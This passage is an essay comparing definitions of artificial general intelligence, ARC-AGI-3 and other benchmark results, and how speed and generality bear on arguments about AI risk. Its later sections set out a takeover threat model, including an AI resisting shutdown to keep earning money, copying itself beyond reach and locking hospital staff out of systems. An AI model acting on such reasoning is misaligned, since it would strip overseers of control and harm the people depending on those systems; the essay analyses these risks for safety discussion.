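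Legg and Hutter deliberately left thinking time out of their definition of intelligence, calling limits on resources "superfluous, or wrong" in such a definition. They argue that mentioning these limits adds nothing if they are unavoidable, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Their formula does reward learning from little data, since a player betting on a biased coin wins more by spotting the bias after ten tosses than after a thousand.

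Speed could still matter to a player who will eventually die. A person who makes one guess a minute, day and night, makes about 26 million guesses in fifty years. That is enough in many environments. For example, if the reward on each turn is at most half the previous turn's, the first 20 turns provide all but about a millionth of the total. But another environment could give its whole reward on the billionth turn, and only a much faster player would live long enough to collect it.

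Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, so the nurse can't pass or fail. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about more complex ones. They called the brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes information from the senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might score as well as a person. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because the measure depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable.

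Even an approximate ranking would depend on odd features of the formula. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines. So if a learning program outscored the nurse, that might only show that the program was better at toy problems.

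José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe added time as a factor in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They wanted a practical test for people, animals and programs that researchers could stop at any time. The test starts with simple, short exercises and makes them harder as the agent succeeds. An exercise's complexity depends on both the length of its program and its running time. Each doubling of the running time adds roughly one bit, so a 30-bit program that runs for a million steps counts as about 50 bits.

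Their test also limits the agent's real time. A fast mind can make more moves in that time and learn more from them. Acting quickly without thinking doesn't help, because the exercises are balanced so that random moves earn nothing on average. The sped-up nurse would therefore score higher if she had been running out of time before, and the same if she hadn't.

### Learning from little experience

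Chollet measures skill-acquisition efficiency by experience instead of hours. Suppose the nurse learns chess from fifty games. If her mind ran a thousand times faster but had exactly the same thoughts, her efficiency would be unchanged, because she would still have started with the same knowledge, played fifty games and reached the same standard. Her efficiency would rise only if she used the extra speed to think more about each game, as the fast baker did with each loaf.

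ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An ordinary adult automatically meets this definition if "a human" means a typical person, but nobody meets it if the phrase means whichever person learns each skill best.

The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. To score an AI on a level, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the median number of actions among people who completed that level on their first try, divides it by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the median person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches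 untrained humans*, internal reasoning steps don't count as actions, so an AI can think for any length of time without losing points.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100 per cent. According to *VISTA* (2026), which uses the same human data, 486 members of the public took part, and ten new players tried each game. The organisers kept a game if at least two of the ten completed every level, so up to eight could have failed.

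The people also had at most 30 minutes for each game, which would feel like 50 hours at *k* = 100. A player who was stuck could think for a subjective day before her next move without using an extra action. So a speed-up could raise a person's results even on a test based on Chollet's definition, because the human trials added a deadline that isn't part of the definition.

AI scores on the test have risen extremely fast, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

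| Model | Date in 2026 | Set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | Official harness | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official harness | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
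| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Not stated | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | Not stated | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | Not stated | 100.00% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's results table, which lists one score per model but not the harness used. GPT-6's score there, 99.95 per cent, is close to Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the November scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7 per cent.

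The gap between Astra's two scores comes mostly from differences in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model in the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported large gains for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two changes. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard set-up so that comparisons are fair.

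People had no scratch pad in the trials, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions people played under. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

Astra's results also suggest how more thinking affects a mind whose structure stays the same. Users can set how much effort the model puts into reasoning. More effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness, where the model kept losing its earlier thoughts. Its score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, though it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, which let the model keep its earlier thoughts, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every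 setting. Extra effort made little difference there, partly because a model at 97 per cent has little room to improve.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But action counts leave out what the learner already knew, which Chollet's definition includes. A model trained on thousands of similar games may need few actions on a new one without being an efficient learner. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the previous Opus model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic could have trained it on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3 after the format became public, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

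ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

### Skilled adults, educated adults and paid work

Other definitions compare a system directly with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by how well they do across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. The "Expert" and "Virtuoso" levels require reaching the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

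The nurse is at the Emerging level because, although she is skilled at nursing, her accounting is compared with that of people who can do accounts, and most adults are unskilled at most trades. A faster mind would give her time to learn many more trades, which could raise her to Competent without any change in how she learns.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

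| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

These scores describe models that are now out of date. They also depend on adding the ten numbers together, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative. If an evaluator multiplied the numbers instead, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

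Many adults would score below 100 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, and that a college degree isn't enough. A deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, so she would not be a general intelligence by this standard, though few people would doubt her general intelligence because she is deaf.

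Speed is worth ten points directly and affects tests worth another seven, such as thinking of as many ideas as possible or scanning a picture quickly. A faster mind could gain some of these 17 points, but not always all of them, because the speed tests include copying text and drawing circles with a mouse, which also depend on how fast a person's hand moves. Thinking faster than the tests require adds nothing, so a person who thinks a million times faster than normal gets the same ten points for speed as one who is merely quick.

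OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No individual human meets that standard. The nurse may be better than most people at nursing, but an average plumber, translator or tax adviser does their own job better than she would.

A speed-up could make the largest difference under this definition. If there are 1,000 occupations and each takes 2,000 hours to learn, learning them all would take two million hours, or about 228 years without sleep. At *k* = 1,000 that is 83 days of clock time, if she could learn entirely from books and remember everything. She could then do the thinking in a 40-hour working week in less than two and a half minutes. Real jobs involve waiting for customers, deliveries and test results, so the overall gain would be smaller. But a person who clearly fails the definition at normal speed might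 satisfy it at high speed with the same brain.

It is hard to test whether an AI meets OpenAI's definition. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of job tasks, so it is unclear how close Astra comes to meeting the definition. Profit cannot replace such a test. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that generates $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

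### Counting in expert hours

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, includes a time limit in the definition. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage. A one-day AGI would have to write better essays than experts can in a day, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out medium-term plans better than experts can in a month.

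The nurse doesn't meet this standard, except perhaps for tasks so short that expertise hardly matters. If she has the same deadline as the experts, a faster mind would help. At *k* = 1,000, one hour gives her 1,000 hours to study law before writing a legal opinion, while the lawyer has an hour and years of training. If she has no deadline, she could do the same studying at normal speed, so a faster mind wouldn't help.

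METR's time horizon uses a similar scale. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's horizon is the length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks come mainly from software and related technical work, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things a person can do in two working days. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs.

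METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts, so running a model on faster hardware doesn't by itself raise its horizon. The horizon does depend partly on how fast the experts think. If they all thought a thousand times faster and the tasks involved no waiting, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a horizon of 58 seconds instead.

### Replacing "general" with "adaptable"

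Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialised, and propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills.

They give three tests for a definition of AGI. The goal must be feasible in theory. The definition must be consistent, so a definition of general intelligence must describe something general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They think every popular definition fails at least one test.

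Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as infeasible because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment. That is true, but the measure has no pass mark, so a system can improve its score without getting near the top, which weakens the objection. They reject the definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent because both apply the word "general" to something based on human abilities. Changing the word to "human-level" would answer that complaint, but Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the wording matters when it defines the goal of a whole field, since people who think humans are general may try only to imitate them. They also say OpenAI's definition can't be assessed because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of job tests.

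Their own proposal has trouble with the same tests. Read literally, it isn't feasible, because many adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly and no system can learn to play better than that. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would solve this. The proposal is consistent, but mainly because it doesn't use the word "general". The range of tasks it requires is at least as wide as in several of the definitions they reject. They also write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, so it is unclear whether one system has to cover the whole range or many systems can share it.

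Assessing it would be difficult too. A researcher can time how long a system takes to learn one skill, but checking that it can learn any human skill requires the same endless list of tests as OpenAI's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues also admit they haven't defined "utility", so nobody can say which tasks beyond human ability count.

"Speed" is also ambiguous. They call their definition most similar to Chollet's, but he counts experience, while they write of minimising "adaptation time". If that means clock time, a faster chip makes a system more intelligent, and a person who learns Latin from books at *k* = 1,000 becomes a thousand times more adaptable. If it means the amount of experience, she is no more adaptable than before.

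| Definition | Does an ordinary adult qualify? | Would she score higher if sped up? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | No pass mark, and her score is unknown | No, unless a reward comes too late for a normal lifetime |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe: timed test | No pass mark | Yes, if she was short of time |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | No pass mark, but people are the reference point | No, unless she thinks more about each experience |
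| Morris and colleagues: levels | Yes, at the Emerging level | Yes, if she uses the time to learn more skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: well-educated adult | Often not | Yes, by 17 points at most from the timed abilities |
| OpenAI: economically valuable work | No | Yes, probably by a lot |
| Ngo: *t*-AGI | No, once expertise matters | Yes, if she has the same deadline as the experts |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: superhuman adaptable intelligence | No | Yes, if speed means clock time |

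### If people qualify, do language models?

Several of these standards are harder for a person to meet than they appear. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, think people often apply such standards to machines but not to one another. In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, they argued that current language models already have general intelligence if individual humans do.

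According to Johnson's summary for the university, Chen and his co-authors begin by arguing that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superhuman ability. Experts make mistakes in their own fields, and nobody calls people less general because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Chen and his co-authors also treat speed and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition, so by their definition a sped-up person is just as general as before.

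They then consider the kinds of evidence we accept from people, in three tiers:

1. At the Turing-test level, someone can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
2. At the expert level, someone wins olympiad gold medals, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
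3. At the superhuman level, someone makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that the best models reach the first two tiers. Hardly anyone reaches the third, so demanding it of a machine would be unfair.

LeCun could accept all of this without calling language models general. The conclusion depends on individual humans being generally intelligent, and he denies that they are.

People who think humans are general can still question whether the same achievement is equally good evidence of generality in a person and a machine. A teenager who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also learn to run a shop, because human abilities tend to go together, so the medal is evidence of much more than mathematical ability. It is weaker evidence of breadth when a program wins it, because the program may lack those other abilities. Chen and his co-authors partly answer this by looking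 at many fields, but the fields still have to include the ones where machines are most likely to be weak.

Goldfeder and colleagues think one such weakness is adapting to unfamiliar places. They argue that language alone isn't enough for intelligence, and cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must enter a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Chen and his co-authors reply to objections about AI's lack of a body with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking's case shows that a mind can be intelligent without working hands, but not that language models could find the coffee. A fair version of the test would let the models direct someone else.

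*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the models in the 2025 study by Hendrycks and colleagues fail the well-educated-adult standard because they don't match people across the whole range of abilities. The clearest example is long-term memory storage, where the models scored zero.

A human case makes it harder to treat this as decisive. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events or facts, yet he scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. Most people would still have called him generally intelligent, at least in the sense of what he could already do. On the potential view he was much less general, since he couldn't have learned a new profession. A model's poor memory is therefore a serious objection if Chen and his co-authors mean the ability to learn whatever a person can, but not if they mean what the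 model can already do.

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over minutes instead of years. In March 2026, soon after the *Nature* comment appeared, every leading model scored below 1 per cent on games that members of the public could learn in half an hour. That was good evidence that the models lacked an ordinary human ability, though the harness may have understated their performance. By November, models from three companies were scoring above 97 per cent. A critic who denies that the newest models are as general as a person now needs different evidence, such as how much of a new job the models can still do a month after someone teaches it to them.

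## What arguments about AI risk need from the word "general"

A model that forgot a new job within a month would be less general than a person, but that wouldn't make it safe, since it could do a lot of harm in a month. To see how much generality matters, it helps to set out the usual argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic:

1. An AI outperforms people at the skills that give power, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, making money, planning and inventing technology.
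2. It pursues aims that people don't share.
3. People can't stop it or correct it.

If all three steps are true, the AI can get its way at people's expense. None of them uses the word "general", though the first and third depend on what the AI can do.

### Enough breadth in the right skills

An AI could beat the best human teams at all five of those skills and still be unable to fold laundry, interpret sonar or judge from a retinal photograph whether someone smokes. It wouldn't be general by Yampolskiy's all-or-nothing definition, but people couldn't use those gaps to stop it. A mind that could eventually master anything but needed a thousand years to learn each new skill would be more general and much less dangerous.

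Other gaps in an AI's abilities do protect people. A chess engine can't prevent anyone from unplugging it, however well it plays. An AI that was brilliant at hacking but couldn't plan more than an hour ahead might break into a bank and then get caught. People also respond to an attack by changing passwords, cutting cables and trying things the attacker hasn't seen before, so a dangerous AI would have to keep learning. The argument therefore needs an AI general enough that people can't find a gap and use it. How general that is depends partly on what help the AI can get, since an AI that can't do laboratory work might pay someone who can.

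*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that being far superior in one or two respects might be enough. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. Their victories show that one group can defeat another without being able to think anything the other can't. But because local allies and European diseases also helped the conquistadors, the example doesn't show how much a group can achieve by thinking better.

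A single program doesn't need all the skills either. Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that, two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same of AI and mental tasks. But an army with trucks, cranes and guns easily beats one without them, even though none of its machines can do everything. Similarly, a program that was good at planning could use specialised programs for the rest.

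Some dangers require even less breadth. If a terrorist provides the goal, an AI that is expert only at designing viruses could be enough, and the argument doesn't need its second step.

### "Humans aren't general, so the worry lapses"

In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker wrote that people usually describe AGI either circularly, as "smarter than humans" without defining "smarter", or mystically, as a power to solve any problem. He thought there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so we should expect neither AGI nor an existential threat. He did see real dangers in AI, such as mass unemployment and systems that deceive people, but thought each would need its own remedy.

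LeCun is the best-known defender of the premise that humans are specialised, but he doesn't draw Pinker's conclusion from it. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, which discusses a talk he gave at MIT, he expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. If they do, the first step of the risk argument is true whatever we call the machines. Goldfeder and colleagues say that an AI doesn't have to be general to be powerful.

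LeCun's reason for not worrying concerns the second step. The Decoder reports him as saying that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That is true, but an AI could resist people without wanting to dominate them. A system whose only aim was to make money for a client would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could make no money once it was off. Whether real systems would act on such reasons is an important question, but the answer doesn't depend on how specialised humans are.

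In the second round of the debate, Aaronson told Pinker that we can see aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools only because we can still do so many things that they can't. He asked what would happen when machines did everything important much better than we do. Pinker answered that even one task, driving, had turned out to be extremely hard to automate, and that nobody had a good reason to build a copy of a whole human. Aaronson compared him to a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could ever play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that each job was hard, but the idea of such a device still made sense.

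Aaronson has the stronger argument. Pinker's point about difficulty is a reason to expect the first step to take longer, but it doesn't show that the step is incoherent. Since 2022, single language models have also become good at many subjects, which Pinker didn't expect.

Denying that intelligence is general does help against one careless argument, that a system can design a new virus because it is AGI. An AI could match a well-educated adult on every test and still be poor at virology, as most well-educated adults are, so someone has to check its virology skills specifically.

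### "Humans are universal, so no AI could be beyond us"

The opposite view, that humans can understand anything, can also seem reassuring. Deutsch (2019) applies it to AI risk in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that technology can speed up human thought too, so it is a fallacy to worry that AGIs would be uniquely dangerous because they could run on better and better hardware. The idea has persuaded some people. The online post *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* rejects the usual case for AI risk and predicts that any real AGI will be a universal explainer, and so a person.

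But even if Deutsch is right about what people can think, an advantage in speed alone could be decisive. Imagine two equally good chess players, one with a minute for each move and the other with 10,000 minutes, which is about a week. The first player loses, even though she can understand all her opponent's moves after the game and might have found them herself with enough time. People trying to stop an AI would also have a deadline, such as the moment when it finishes copying itself to other computers, and anything they worked out after that would come too late.

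*Are Human Brains Universal?*, an online essay, discusses whether AIs would be further above us than we are above chimpanzees. It suggests that a superintelligence would solve the same problems as human civilisation, only more efficiently. It grants that such an AI might quickly solve problems that would take people centuries, and could follow many lines of thought at once. Critics reply that the question doesn't matter much for safety, because a purely quantitative advantage can still be enormous.

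Aaronson's ceiling on computing power doesn't protect us either. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he says that if future minds only thought ten thousand times faster than ours, we could still understand history by playing it in extreme slow motion. At that speed, following one day of the AI's thinking would take about 27 years. A historian might manage that, but it would be too slow for someone deciding whether to turn the machine off. Aaronson wasn't denying that AIs could be dangerous, and in 2022 he announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

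Speeding people up as well would protect them only if human thought got faster at about the same time as the AI's. An AI's owners can move it to a faster chip as soon as they have one, but nobody knows how to make a brain run ten thousand times faster. In his interview with Deutsch, Patel also doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. Deutsch points out that writing has helped people think for thousands of years, but they still read only a few hundred words a minute. If people relied on other AIs to keep up, their safety would depend on whether those AIs shared their aims.

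Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that the remedy is to give them full rights and a place in an open society. He expects some to become criminals, and courts to punish them with fines that reduce their access to physical resources. He argues that a criminal AGI couldn't easily escape this punishment by copying itself, because it would have to share its hardware and other possessions with the copies. These arguments concern the second and third steps, and they deserve an answer even from someone who rejects his theory of explanation. But the legal remedy might not work on a much faster mind, because a six-month trial would feel like 5,000 years to an AGI thinking ten thousand times faster than its judge.

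If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything, this could still make AI safer, because an AI could explain its plans and people could check the explanation if they had enough time. That is a reason to delay important decisions until people have finished checking them.

### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement estimates that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If a machine needs *s* transistor steps, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, and each transistor switches a billion times a second, the machine runs faster than a brain by a factor of

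*k* = 1,000,000,000 / (100 × *s*) = 10,000,000 / *s*.

The supplement assumes that *s* is 1,000, which gives 10,000. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Transistor steps in a row per spike | Speed compared with a brain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 times faster |
| 1,000 | 10,000 times faster |
| 100,000 | 100 times faster |
| 10,000,000 | The same |

The supplement calls 1,000 generous, since it allows for a spike whose strength changes a thousand times along its route, with each change depending on the last. The figure isn't meant to cover simulating a neuron's chemistry, and it also leaves out computing whether the neuron should fire. The supplement says there is no consensus on how many transistors that computation would take, but its writers would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in a row. If it added exactly a thousand steps, the machine would still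 be 5,000 times faster than a brain.

Computers also spend time moving data between memory and processors, which the estimate ignores. So 10,000 is a rough estimate of what present hardware might allow if someone solved the hard part, which is writing the right program. It isn't a measurement of any existing AI.

In The Technium, Kelly argues that the claim that any universal computer can imitate any other holds only if we ignore time, and that human-like thinking in real time probably needs something like human tissue rather than silicon. Even if Kelly is right, the first step of the risk argument doesn't require human-like thinking, just as chess engines beat Carlsen without thinking the way he does.

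### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kelly's more important objection is that thinking can't replace experiments. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading every published paper and reflecting on it, because the experiments take months or years and thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, and researchers then have to check them against reality in real time. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science considerably but denies that it will produce instant discoveries.

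He is right about that, and Amdahl's law shows why. Suppose a new weapon takes nine months of thinking and three months of tests. At *k* = 10,000, the thinking takes about 40 minutes, but the tests still take three months, so the project is only about four times faster. However, the people trying to stop the AI have to wait for their tests too. If each side works on one project at a time, they would finish ten in ten years while the AI finished forty. An AI could therefore win a long contest without instant discoveries.

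The delays also vary from one skill to another. A hacker with a copy of the target software can test an attack in seconds. Someone trying to persuade people has to wait for them to read and reply, though a program can talk to thousands at once. Biology experiments are among the slowest to give results, so Kelly's objection is a much better reason to doubt that an AI could soon cure ageing than to doubt that it could soon break into a power company.

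AI research matters especially because an AI that improved AI could increase its own advantage. Kelly thinks this would also take trial and error, not just thought. Many of the experiments are training runs, so researchers often wait for computing power. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can in one version of their model, but not in another that accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models. If the second version is right, much faster researchers would spend most of their time waiting. Four companies are too few to settle the question, and the data covers only human researchers. Researchers who thought 10,000 times faster might choose different experiments and learn more from each one.

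### What to say instead of "general"

Someone who warns that "an AGI could shut down a hospital" leaves the reader to guess what the AI can do. A more useful warning would specify the tasks, the speed, the experience and the tools:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Which tasks | Finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and using it to lock the staff out |
| How fast | Within six hours, when the hospital needs two days to install a repair |
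| Learned from how much experience | After twenty practice attempts on similar software |
| With which tools | Internet access and a rented computer, but no human help |

Changing any one of these can change the danger. If the AI needed three days, a hospital that had already heard of the flaw could repair it first. If it needed ten thousand attempts on the hospital's own system, the staff would probably notice. If it needed someone to plug a device into a machine on the ward, a locked door might stop it. The hospital's tools also matter, and they might include an equally fast AI looking for the same flaw.

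LeCun, Hassabis and Deutsch could all accept the result of such a test without agreeing on whether humans are general. Safety researchers could run the test on a copy of the hospital's software, with no patients at risk. It would show only whether the AI could carry out the attack, leaving whether the AI would ever try to the second step.
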